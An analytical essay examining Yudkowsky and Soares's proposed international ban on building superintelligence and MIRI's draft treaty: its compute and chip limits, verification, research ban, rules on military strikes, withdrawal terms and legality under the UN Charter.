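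Another weakness of the comparison with North Korea is that North Korea did build the weapons, and building is what the AI treaty would forbid. The example helps only if building superintelligence is like launching the missiles. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is, but a government could break the ban without intending to build superintelligence. It may want a somewhat better AI for its army or its banks, and expect to stop in time. Nobody knows at what point further progress would be fatal, which is Yudkowsky and Soares's own reason for a limit of eight chips, so no step along the way looks like suicide to the people taking it. They partly recognise this elsewhere on the website, where they write that the governments most likely to cheat are those that see superintelligence as a strategic asset, or as a mirage that distracts them from profitable AI tools.

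### How far the coalition can deter a gambler

Enforcement is a good answer to the gambler if he is alone and weaker than the coalition. It works even if he thinks AI poses no risk, because he only has to believe that he will lose his datacenter and perhaps a war. He also has little reason to invest billions of dollars in a site that six powers have promised to destroy. This would probably be enough for a moderately powerful country that buys its chips abroad, and the coalition could refuse to sell it chips long before anyone considered bombing.

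This answer is weak if the country taking the gamble is the United States or China. Both versions of the argument include these two countries in the coalition from the start, along with Russia and Britain. A coalition without the United States would face the leading AI power and its nuclear arsenal, and could hardly surround it the way the website describes. Alexander makes a related complaint. He does not doubt that the major countries could run a decent arms control regime once they agreed, but he wanted to read more about how to get them to agree.

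Enforcement is supposed to replace belief in the danger, but it also depends on that belief. To threaten a nuclear power convincingly, the members must fear its datacenter more than its missiles. Leaders who put the danger at 95 per cent might do so, but those who put it at 5 or 10 per cent would have much more trouble justifying a strike that could get their own cities destroyed, and the state taking the gamble would know that. The threat is most convincing when a group of frightened great powers faces a sceptical smaller state. If scepticism is widespread, more states will gamble and fewer will be willing to stop them.

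Yudkowsky and Soares adequately explain what to do about one reckless leader, but not what to do if most leaders have read the arguments and think the risk is real but modest. In that case they would have to rely on persuasion, and they admit they cannot promise it will work. They write that the open question is whether world leaders will come to believe them.

### The wording of 2023 and the wording of 2025

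The most important way the book softens the 2023 TIME article's position is by adding steps before a strike. The article treated any large GPU cluster outside the agreement as a target, and intelligence about one was enough for a strike. In the book's scenario, the country intends to use its datacenter to advance AI, and the allies first explain their fear, ask it not to build, warn it, and offer it a place in the treaty. The book also adds cyberattacks and sabotage, which may kill nobody, to the allies' options. But the allies do not have to try these first, so a government that bombed the datacenter straight after the warning would still be following the book.

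The website widens the range of countries that might face force. Yudkowsky's article and the book's printed scenario are both about a country outside the agreement. The online answer applies to "any nation-state" determined to press ahead, which includes a member that cheats. Russia, the outsider in Yudkowsky's 2023 example, is now one of the enforcers in both the book and the online answer, and neither names the country that refuses.

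Both texts now describe the strike as self-defence, whereas the article told governments to fear a shooting war less than a breach. This makes the coalition sound less like a police force and gives it a better claim to legitimacy, though not a secure one. The United Nations Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and a half-built datacenter is not an armed attack. Israel also claimed self-defence for its raid on Osirak, and the Security Council condemned the raid. The self-defence claim also does little to restrict the coalition, because the members decide for themselves when they feel threatened.

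The book and its online answers treat nuclear war differently. The book's scenario does not repeat the article's demand that governments openly rank preventing AI extinction above preventing nuclear war. It keeps the reasoning behind that demand by comparing how many people datacenters and nuclear weapons can kill, and the allies are still ready to strike a country that threatens nuclear retaliation. The policy on such strikes is unchanged, and the book's example is, if anything, starker. Under the article's proposal, the allies would accept "some risk" of a nuclear exchange. In the book, they go ahead despite an explicit threat, and it does not specify what level of risk would be too high.

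The online answer mentions nuclear weapons only as a precedent and as a danger that even North Korea respects. It says that "war" might follow a strike. This could mean nuclear war, since the country that escalates could have nuclear weapons, but readers have to infer that, whereas the book says it explicitly. Alexander, who would have preferred a brief reference to the usual methods of arms control, called the book's section on strikes "unmissable".

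## What the book's draft treaty forbids and how violations would be found

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, sets a limit of sixteen chips, twice the limit in the book. The first ten of its fifteen articles cover what states must stop doing and how others would check that they had stopped. Those ten articles contain most of the numbers that the 2023 article lacked.

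The drafters describe these thresholds as guesses. They write that they are "not policymakers" and do not know international law well. They offer the text as an illustration and expect governments to spread its contents over several treaties. They think a real treaty would probably leave such figures to later agreements, but they included them to make the text more concrete. At least one threshold changed late, from eight H100-equivalents in the working draft that Scher described in August 2025 to sixteen in the published text. The drafters concede in a footnote that sixteen is twice the limit that the book treats as clearly safe, but they think it is "likely still safe for some time yet".

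### A definition and a presumption

In Article I, each party promises not to develop ASI or permit "activities that materially advance toward ASI". The treaty defines ASI as any AI so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". This is narrower than the usual meaning, since an AI might beat people at every mental task and still be unable to kill them all. The definition also can't be used to decide a case beforehand, because nobody can safely test whether a system meets it and a developer can always claim to have been aiming for something less capable.

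To get round this, the draft treaty requires the parties to presume that an AI project is aiming for superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without permission from the treaty's agency. If a bank trained a fraud detector with twice the permitted computation and didn't ask first, the parties would have to assume it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever its managers intended.

The presumption matters because a later article allows force against work aimed at ASI. An accuser would have to prove only the size of the training run, which is much easier than proving its owners' intent. The draft has no rule on how an accused state could rebut the presumption. It also leaves unclear whether failing to report a run of permitted size breaks "the limits".

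### The limits on training

The draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone planning a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP must report it and wait for approval, while smaller runs need neither. By the rule of thumb for language models, training a model with 20 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens of text would fall just below the 10²⁴ limit.

A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, the further training of a finished model, and to all further training of models that existed before the treaty. Scher and colleagues, whose November agreement has the same ceilings, explain the lower one by pointing out that by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to copy. Governments cannot recall the copies, but they can forbid people to improve them much.

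These limits are low by industry standards. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the November agreement, about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP as of 2025, starting with GPT-4. The ban therefore starts at less than a tenth of GPT-4's computation, whereas the 2023 open letter would have paused only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Scher and colleagues set the ceiling below the level they expect to be dangerous with present algorithms, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

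The treaty would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) to administer the limits. Its Executive Council has fifteen members: the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council and ten states elected by the parties. Before a training run in the middle range, the developer's government must send ISIA the training code and an estimate of the computation, and let ISIA staff examine the data under supervision. The run is approved if ISIA does not respond within thirty days, but ISIA can extend its review any number of times. During training, ISIA can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model's behaviour looks worrying.

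Yudkowsky wanted limits that would fall over time. The draft treaty sets no timetable for lowering them, but its Director-General can lower them immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. ISIA may also test models from permitted runs to find out whether the limits are still safe. The treaty does not require the agency to lower the limits, and the agency could also raise them.

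The draft allows more exemptions than the 2023 article, in which Yudkowsky considered exempting only AI trained on biology. Two-thirds of the Executive Council could authorise runs above the ceiling for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, if the Director-General considers them safe. Armies and governments would still get no exemption from the limits, but ISIA would adapt its inspections to sites sensitive for national security.

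### What sixteen chips can do

The hardware rule covers any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links, or work together on one job. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each party must find all such groups on its territory and bring them into sites it has declared to ISIA.

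A short calculation, which is not the drafters', explains the choice of sixteen. The treaty rates an H100 at 990 TFLOP/s, or 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that in practice, sixteen of them manage

16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

A laboratory with as many chips as the limit allows would need about 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the reporting threshold, and about five years to reach 10²⁴, the threshold for a ban. Scher and colleagues assume faster, less precise arithmetic and chips running at 50 per cent of capacity, and get 7.3 days and two years. On either estimate, training a banned model would take years, so inspectors can mostly leave laboratories within the chip limit alone.

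The protection is weaker for post-training. On the same assumptions, sixteen H100s reach the ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in six months, though Scher and colleagues estimate ten weeks. Somebody could download a powerful public model and illegally improve it on hardware that nobody has to declare.

Better algorithms would weaken the chip limit much further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability has been falling by two-thirds every year. If that continued, a model that would now take sixteen chips five years to train would take the same chips twenty months after one year of progress, and a little over two months after three. To protect as well as it does now, the limit would have to drop from sixteen chips to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of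 most home computers, so after five years the limit would be below the capacity of a single ordinary PC. A sudden advance could weaken the limit by a similar amount at once. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, alone saved about two years' worth of computation.

The draft would let even the world's largest datacenter keep running existing models, as long as inspectors can confirm that it does no forbidden training. The 2023 article would have shut the largest datacenters down. In their commentary on the same rule in the November agreement, Scher and colleagues add that large sites could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely.

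The draft is stricter on small laboratories than most readers of the article would have expected. MIRI compares sixteen H100s to a well-funded university lab's cluster. Most individuals would be unaffected, since that many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Yudkowsky had asked for every GPU sold to be tracked, but the draft only requires the parties to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of loose chips.

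The draft treaty reserves supervised chips for its members and forbids non-members to have covered clusters at all. Admitting monitors would therefore no longer protect a non-member, as it apparently did in Yudkowsky's TED talk. Members must normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-members. They also need ISIA's permission to export other chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, including the processors in phones and laptops. A non-member would therefore lose much more than AI, which is probably the treaty's strongest incentive to join short of force.

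### Finding violations

In 2023 Yudkowsky relied on sales records and intelligence services to find forbidden clusters, whereas under the draft treaty ISIA tracks AI chips from fabrication to installation. A plant that ISIA cannot monitor must stop making them. Each party submits a register of its covered clusters that lists the location, type and number of the chips, and their serial numbers where these exist. It must update the register every 90 days. Moving chips requires two weeks' notice. A broken chip counts as working until ISIA certifies its destruction, so that a state can't hide chips by reporting them as scrap.

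At declared sites, ISIA would use the methods Scher and Thiergart surveyed in 2024, including cameras, power measurements, slow links between groups of chips, and rerunning declared work. If the agency decided that these methods could not rule out forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. Many of the methods still needed years of development, so this clause could bring the treaty's milder treatment of large datacenters close to the shutdown proposed in 2023, at least at first.

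Undeclared sites are the harder problem. Parties agree not to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote surveillance, and not to hide sites from them. The draft encourages but does not require parties to look for dangerous work in non-party countries too. To encourage insiders to come forward, it protects anyone who reports a hidden datacenter or forbidden research in good faith from prosecution and dismissal, and offers asylum to them and their whole family. Secrecy clauses in their employment contracts would not bind them.

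A party that suspects a violation can request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to the site at short notice. A majority of the Executive Council must approve it. No country has a veto, so the other members could send inspectors into the United States or China against its will. The host government has 24 hours to open the site, and during that time officials may watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. A day is too short to remove thousands of chips unnoticed, but long enough to erase the record of their use. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must accept the inspectors, and no country has to allow more than twenty inspections a year.

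These procedures help only if somebody knows where to look. The table shows how easily governments could find a cluster, according to Scher and colleagues, and how long the cluster would need for a forbidden run, under the same assumptions as the calculation above.

| Size of cluster | Forbidden post-training (10²³ FLOP) | Forbidden training (10²⁴ FLOP) | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 6 months | 5 years | Difficult |
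| 100 H100s | 1 month | 10 months | Becoming difficult below this size |
| 1,000 H100s | 3 days | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |

The main concern is a violator with a few hundred or a thousand chips. A thousand H100s would cost roughly $30 million at the 2025 price, which any government and many companies can afford. That many chips could complete a banned training run in a month, and the drafters do not know whether anyone would notice them. One such run would probably not produce superintelligence, since developers had already done dozens of larger runs without producing it. The treaty would still treat the run as a breach and attribute it to an attempt to build ASI.

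At this size the coalition depends on each government to police its own territory. Scher assumed in his talk that most companies would report their chips because they generally obey the law, and that the police would deal with the rest. He was less confident that one country could check another's policing. If China says it has told its citizens to hand in their GPUs, the United States does not really know whether they have. The problem is worse if the government itself is cheating, because the police would be helping to hide the chips.

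A country outside the treaty would not have to provide a register or allow inspections, so the coalition would still have to rely on its own intelligence to monitor it, as in the 2023 proposal.

### The ban on research

The largest addition to the 2023 proposal is a ban on research. Yudkowsky's article would have let scientists keep inventing and publishing better training methods, as long as nobody used them in a training run above the ceiling. Article VIII of the draft treaty also restricts developing those methods.

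Restricted research covers improvements to the methods that produce the most capable models, training methods that work on scattered or consumer hardware, approaches to AI other than machine learning, better AI chips, and better ways of making them. The first category is so broad that it would include designing a model that is cheaper to run but no more capable than existing ones. Writing better instructions for an existing model would remain unrestricted, because that does not change its parameters. ISIA would sort all restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work that they must prohibit. The draft does not say how ISIA would decide between the two, but it would bar anyone from funding, teaching, publishing or otherwise assisting prohibited research.

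The drafters need the research ban because better algorithms would undo the chip limit. *Why a research ban?*, on the same website, argues that if people could train powerful AI on home computers, measures against superintelligence would have to become onerous and would still fail sooner. The research ban is partly a way to spare people outside AI research from inspection.

The same page estimates that a ban on publishing new AI algorithms would deter "perhaps 99.9 percent of people" and leaves the rest to the police and intelligence services. The figure is a guess, and how reassuring it is depends on how many people it applies to. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. If one in a thousand were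 undeterred, that would be five people in the first group, seventy in the second, and ten thousand in a population of ten million. Few of the ten thousand could invent anything important, but they could try without a datacenter. Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI.

Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the American export rules that treated encryption as a weapon until 1996, but *Restricting Dangerous Research* concludes from that period that a country can hardly stop research from spreading, especially abroad. The rules kept an American teacher named Junger from admitting foreign students to his class. In 2000 the government removed most restrictions on exporting retail and open-source encryption software, and Junger won his case in court. A worldwide treaty would leave research fewer places to go than those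 rules did. It would also have less room for failure, because the drafters fear that a single discovery could make the whole system unworkable.

The ban would slow research a great deal even if some people broke it. Companies now spend billions of dollars on AI, hire openly and publish many of their results. Most of that would stop, and a group working in secret would lack the money, large computers and colleagues that companies have now. Whether slowing research is enough depends on how many discoveries separate present AI from superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say they do not know the number, and mention one and five as possibilities.

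### Penalties and surveillance of researchers

Each government would have to set up an agency, or empower an existing one, to punish people who do restricted research. The draft does not specify sentences, except that they should fit the offence and deter others. Scher and colleagues think the sentences may have to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the 1946 American law on atomic secrets. In a footnote, the drafters suggest that states might extend the law on crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who deliberately tries to build ASI. The threats in the 2023 article were directed at countries and their datacenters, and it contained no penalties for individuals.

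To check that governments enforce the ban, ISIA could interview researchers and place its own auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. It could also monitor the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in a neighbouring field. This could include a programmer who helped to train a chatbot in 2024, when doing so was legal, and later became a schoolteacher.

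Critics can reasonably object that such powers could be abused. A government that wanted to silence a computer scientist could classify her work as restricted, and it could use a general duty to watch researchers as an excuse to watch anyone with technical skills. The Director-General can also expand what counts as restricted research overnight, for up to thirty days, if a security risk seems to require it.

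Yudkowsky and Soares answer in *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* that states already have the power to ban dangerous technology. They argue that one more ban would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. They do not want states to intervene lightly, but they think superintelligence justifies intervention by any reasonable standard. They also argue that governments could enforce a ban now without intruding much on ordinary people, because advanced AI still needs huge numbers of specialized chips, whereas in ten years a laptop might be enough if progress continues.

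This is a good answer for laptop owners but a poor one for AI researchers. The nuclear comparison also has a weakness, which Scher pointed out in his talk. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies do most of the work on AI. Controlling AI would reach much further into civilian life and affect people who never chose to work on state secrets.

Scher and colleagues go further, conceding that a government could misuse the centralised chips, the monitoring of training and the tracking of researchers. They argue that the present course is far more dangerous, because between one and ten people might gain unrivalled power by building a superintelligence that obeyed them. This argument is meant for readers who think someone could control a superintelligence. MIRI itself believes that almost nobody would live long enough to become a dictator that way. The claim that the present course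 is more dangerous is also hard to reconcile with the ratings Barnett and Scher published in May 2025, in which they rated the danger of a lasting bad regime no higher if companies simply carry on than under a halt. The claim and the ratings are consistent only if the drafters expect the companies' race to become a national one.

Anyone who accepts MIRI's forecast doesn't need the comparison, since even an oppressive treaty would be better than extinction, but a reader who puts the danger at 10 per cent has more reason to ask for safeguards. Scher and colleagues suggest defining the new powers narrowly, putting them under the control of several countries and being open about their use. Under the draft's article on monitoring researchers, ISIA is to keep what it learns as confidential as possible. The article sets no date by which it must stop monitoring a person, and gives that person no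 right of appeal.

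## What the draft treaty says about sanctions, sabotage and military strikes

Article XII of the draft treaty would let a single member state bomb a datacenter in another country without a vote. It is headed "Protective Actions", a term that covers cyber operations, seizures of chips and military strikes against work on ASI. The 2023 article had two sentences on force, while the draft treaty has nine paragraphs, several of which restrict what an attacker may do. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* says that airstrikes should always be a last resort, but that states must have them available.

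### Who may act, and on what evidence

The treaty article begins by claiming that work on ASI anywhere would threaten every party. It cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and adds that the scale and speed of the threat may require "pre-emptive actions". Because the right of self-defence belongs to each state, the article gives the power to act to "a State Party" rather than to the treaty's agency, ISIA. The agency's Executive Council may recommend an attack, but no member has to wait for its recommendation. A single great power could therefore act even if all the others objected, whereas in the 2023 article and the book several great powers confront the offender together.

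The attacking state needs "credible evidence" that somebody is working on ASI, or is about to, in breach of the treaty. It decides for itself what is credible and does not have to show anyone the evidence beforehand. Governments have made terrible mistakes in such judgements, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that it no longer had. A mistake about AI could be even easier to make, because in satellite images a datacenter that only answers chatbot users looks much like one that trains new models.

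The target may be "a Party or a non-Party", which extends the threat to members that cheat. In 2023, Yudkowsky wrote only about non-members. The target may also be any "other actor", such as a company or an armed group whose government cannot or will not stop it.

A breach of the research ban can also justify force, as can breaches of the rules on training runs, chip clusters, chip production and chip monitoring. The 2023 article contained no threats over research. As a safeguard, states may act only if the work is "aimed at" ASI, and the treaty presumes that aim only when an unauthorised project breaks the training limits. A professor who published a cheaper way to train models might be breaking the research ban, but another state would still need credible evidence that her work was aimed at ASI before acting against her country.

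Refusing to admit inspectors does not by itself meet the conditions in Article XII, because it is not on the list. The Executive Council could still treat a refusal as a violation and recommend Protective Actions, and a suspicious government would probably count it as evidence.

### Milder measures first

Except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", a state must try other measures before it uses Protective Actions. The draft lists trade restrictions or economic sanctions, restrictions on assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. This requirement most clearly softens the 2023 article, which included no steps between intelligence about a cluster and an airstrike.

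But the requirement is loose. The article introduces its list with "such as" and doesn't specify an order or how long a measure must be given to work. A government that cancelled visas and sent bombers days later could claim to have tried something else first, though it could hardly claim that bombing was its last resort. The list also omits two steps that the allies take in the book and that a careful government would take anyway, which are to warn the other country and to offer it membership on equal terms.

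Under Article XI, a party that suspects another of cheating must notify it, and the accused party has 36 hours to acknowledge the notice and five days to explain itself. MIRI's *Article XI Dispute Resolution* takes this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer. The drafters halved the time because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

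If the explanation doesn't settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council. The Council decides by majority and can order extra monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. It would have more power than the governing bodies of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. According to *Article VI*, a commentary on that treaty's disputes clause, the treaty doesn't let them impose a resolution on the states in a dispute. Still, ISIA has no army, and each member would decide for itself whether to follow a recommendation to attack.

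Article XI applies only to disputes between parties, so a country outside the treaty has no right to be told of the suspicion or to answer it.

### Three days of computing and five days to reply

The deadlines are short for diplomats but long for computers. Suppose that a member has a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s and starts a forbidden training run just as another member raises its concern. The figures that follow are an illustration and do not come from the drafters. With each chip rated at 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and working at 40 per cent of that rate, the cluster performs

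10,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

It reaches the treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

| Time since the concern was raised | What is due under Article XI | Computation completed |
|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | Acknowledgement | 5.1 × 10²³ FLOP |
| 70 hours | Nothing | 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling |
| 5 days | Explanation | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

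The accused state could meet both deadlines and still finish the run two days before its explanation was due. The explanation would arrive before the run crossed the ceiling only if the cluster contained fewer than about 5,800 H100s. A run on 100,000 H100s would cross it in seven hours, well before the state had to acknowledge the notice.

A challenge inspection could be faster. If the Executive Council approved one within a day and the host took the full 24 hours to open the site, inspectors would arrive after two days, with nearly a day to spare. But this assumes that someone noticed the run in its first hours and that a government hiding 10,000 chips would let the inspectors in.

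Sanctions are even slower, since they usually take months or years to hurt. A state that discovers a large run in progress will therefore almost always be able to call the situation "time-sensitive" and skip the milder steps. The article does not define the phrase, so each attacker decides whether it applies. Its first paragraph describes speed as a feature of ASI threats in general. MIRI hoped that deadlines of hours and days would be fast enough for members to wait for a ruling before acting, but they are too slow for large clusters.

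The milder steps are more likely to work if intelligence services discover the project early, because a country needs months to buy thousands of chips and build a site for them. Sanctions or a refusal to sell the chips could stop the project during that time. The requirement to try other measures first would then work much as intended.

Even a run already in progress is not necessarily an emergency in the ordinary sense. By 2025, developers had trained dozens of models beyond 10²⁴ FLOP, and none had caused human extinction. The same 10,000 chips would need almost ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling. A government that spotted the run on its second day would probably have time to spend a week on Article XI. It could not be sure, because better algorithms may make smaller runs dangerous and nobody knows how large a run has to be to pose a danger. At present, a run can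 count as an emergency simply because it exceeds the legal ceiling. The draft would be safer if it let a state skip the earlier steps only when the state could explain why the extra week was too dangerous.

### What an attacker may and may not do

The article permits cyber operations, the interception or seizure of chip clusters, military action to disable or destroy AI hardware, and the physical disabling of other facilities that directly support AI development. Of these, proponents proposed only military action in 2023. The article does not rank these means, but it requires that any action be "necessary and proportionate", so a state that could stop a project with a computer virus would have trouble justifying bombing it.

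The article does not say whether an attacker may kill researchers. All its examples concern equipment and buildings, but the words "such as" leave the list open. Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025, which the drafters cite as a precedent, damaged nuclear sites and killed several nuclear scientists. The omission is especially serious because breaches of the research ban can justify force, and a few people developing a new approach to AI on ordinary computers would have no datacenter to attack. If the drafters do not want governments to treat such people as targets, they should add a sentence saying so.

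The draft treaty requires an attacker to minimise harm to civilians and essential services "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". This is weak protection, particularly when the target is a datacenter, which may also run banking systems or store hospital records. A state using force under the treaty would still have to obey the laws of war, which forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and which make no exception for the needs of the mission.

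The draft treaty sets stronger limits on the aims of a Protective Action. It bars using one as a pretext for taking territory or resources, changing a government or pursuing wider military goals. It forbids permanent occupation and annexation but not temporary occupation, so soldiers could presumably hold a datacenter long enough to remove its chips.

When the action begins, or "as soon as security permits", the attacker must publish a statement that explains its purpose, names the activities and assets it is targeting, and sets the conditions on which it will stop. This gives the country under attack a way to end the fighting and makes it harder for the attacker to expand its demands later. But the attacker doesn't have to publish its evidence, and with covert sabotage it might claim for years that security didn't permit a statement.

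The attacks must stop without delay if ISIA certifies that the forbidden work has ended, if the target verifiably gives up or loses the chips, or if the attacker itself concludes that the threat has abated. ISIA's certification is the most valuable of these checks because the attacker does not control it, but inspectors would have to reach the site during an armed conflict. One sentence in the separately published text of MIRI's *Article XII* assigns verification to "AIAI", a body the treaty does not create. This is presumably left over from an earlier draft.

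### The promise not to retaliate

Each party promises not to treat another party's "measured" Protective Actions as provocations and not to answer them with reprisals or sanctions. If the United States and China were both members and the United States bombed an illegal datacenter in China, China would already have agreed not to retaliate. The 2023 proposal included no such promise, and the allies accepted the risk of retaliation.

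The promise could prevent a war if the country's government did not know about the illegal project or was glad to be rid of it. It is least reliable when the government ordered the project itself. That government would already have broken its most important promise under the treaty, and it could easily claim that the attack was not measured.

Countries outside the treaty make no promises under it, so a strike on one of them carries the same risk of retaliation as it did before the treaty. Article I requires members to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to stop work on superintelligence in non-party countries. A member that has a defence pact with the target might therefore have to choose between the pact and the treaty.

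After each action, the Executive Council reviews whether it was necessary, proportionate and properly targeted, and reports to the conference of the parties. No country has a veto, so the ruling could go against a great power. As with an illegal training run, the Council could put the attacker's AI work under more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. None of these remedies would pay for destroyed buildings or compensate the families of the dead. The review may make a government think harder before it attacks on weak evidence, but it cannot stop an attack, and it comes after any retaliation has begun.

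### A state that leaves

Article XV of MIRI's draft treaty lets a state leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Nielsen and Simpson (2004) quote almost identical wording from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which requires a state to give the other parties and the Security Council three months' notice and a statement of those events. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice to ISIA but does not require a statement.

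The important difference is that during the twelve months the departing state must either move all its covered chip clusters, and assets such as advanced chip-making machines, out of its territory and into ISIA's control, or make them permanently unusable. ISIA must be able to certify that the state will no longer be capable of building dangerous AI. After the state leaves, other states may still take Protective Actions against it if there is credible evidence that it is working towards ASI.

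Leaving would therefore require the United States to give up most of its AI industry and much of its ability to make advanced chips. A government would have the right to withdraw, but it would be wise to think of the treaty as permanent before signing. The drafters write that these demands go beyond any they readily found in earlier treaties.

The drafters cite the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the sanctions did not stop its nuclear weapons program. Ford, writing in the *Fletcher Forum*, describes proposals to deter other countries from following its example. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the nuclear inspectorate's safeguards work when North Korea left, thought states could not be denied the right to withdraw that is written into the NPT,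 but could be discouraged from using it. A new treaty could include a stricter exit clause.

Article XV could make strikes less likely, since a withdrawing state that had handed over its chips would need years to rebuild its capacity. But a government that withdraws to build superintelligence has strong reason to keep its chips, and if it did, the other members would again have to decide whether to bomb them.

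The drafters mention alternatives that might stop such a state without bombs. China and the United States could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's datacenters. Chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or governments could keep the main datacenters in third countries that would confiscate them if the owner left the treaty. The drafters left these out to stick to "minimal deterrence methods". That is a strange description of a text that includes airstrikes, although a switch in every datacenter would affect even members that comply, while the threat of airstrikes has little effect on them.

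### Why the drafters wrote the threat down

MIRI concedes that a treaty could leave all this unsaid, as similar agreements often do. The drafters wrote it down because they consider the threat of force essential to the treaty, including against leaders who wrongly expect to benefit from superintelligence, and because they think deterrence works better when everyone understands the consequences. An explicit clause also let them include conditions and limits. They add that no treaty can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security. If they are right, leaving out Article XII would remove those limits without preventing military strikes.

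Yudkowsky wanted governments to announce such a threat early so that nobody would start a war by miscalculation. The draft partly does this by limiting unsupervised clusters to the capacity of sixteen H100s, whereas the 2023 article gave no figure. But nobody will believe that the United States would bomb seventeen H100s in a country with nuclear weapons. The draft doesn't state how large a cluster would have to be before the United States would bomb it, and a government that guessed wrong could end up in the kind of war Yudkowsky described.

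The explicit promise not to retaliate also makes attacking another member less risky, so a state might use force that it would not have dared to use without the treaty. Whether the clause reduces violence overall depends on whether it deters more illegal projects than it encourages attacks, and the drafters offer no evidence on that.

The historical cases presented alongside Article XII all come from efforts to stop Iraq and Iran from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The United States and Israel reportedly created Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. In 1998, the United States and Britain bombed Iraq after it obstructed UN weapons inspectors. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and nine days later the United States joined in, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow.

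These cases show that states sometimes attack another country's technology to keep it from becoming dangerous, which is all the drafters claim for them. They are much weaker evidence that such attacks work. Iran replaced its centrifuges after Stuxnet and went on enriching uranium. Inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing of 1998 and did not return for almost four years, so the attack deprived the outside world of its best source of information. The treaty relies on inspectors even more than the outside world did in Iraq.

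The strikes of June 2025 did not settle the matter either, and by March 2026 the United States and Israel were at war with Iran. Just Security's *U.S.-Israel-Iran War*, a collection of legal commentary, includes an article by Marko Milanovic and Michael Schmitt on whether it was lawful to target Ayatollah Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader. Within a year, a limited attack on nuclear sites had led to an attack on the country's leadership, the kind of escalation that Article XII is supposed to prevent. The drafters could not have known this in 2025, but it is a reason to doubt that a treaty provision will keep a war limited.

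Failure would also be worse with AI. Attackers can bomb a nuclear programme again if it recovers, but MIRI believes a single superintelligence would kill everyone.

### Whether international law allows it

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids states to use or threaten force against each other. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the necessary measures, and states must immediately report their actions to the Council. Article XII of the draft treaty does not require such a report, although UN members would still owe one under the Charter.

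Lawyers disagree about how early self-defence may begin. Some take the words about an armed attack literally. Many others allow a state to strike first if an attack is about to happen, and cite the case of the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was carrying supplies to rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". The government of George W. Bush went further and claimed a right to attack threats that were still developing, but few other governments accepted this.

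Article XII depends on something close to Bush's position, since neither building a datacenter nor training a model is an armed attack. A state that launches an armed attack on another also does so deliberately, whereas according to MIRI the builders of a superintelligence would kill everyone, including themselves, without meaning to.

The legal plea of necessity might fit better. It can excuse an otherwise illegal act if that act is the only way to avert a grave and imminent danger. In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker aground off Cornwall, to burn its oil before more reached the coast, and nobody protested. But necessity cannot excuse aggression against another state, and bombing a working datacenter on that state's territory is very different from bombing a wreck outside territorial waters.

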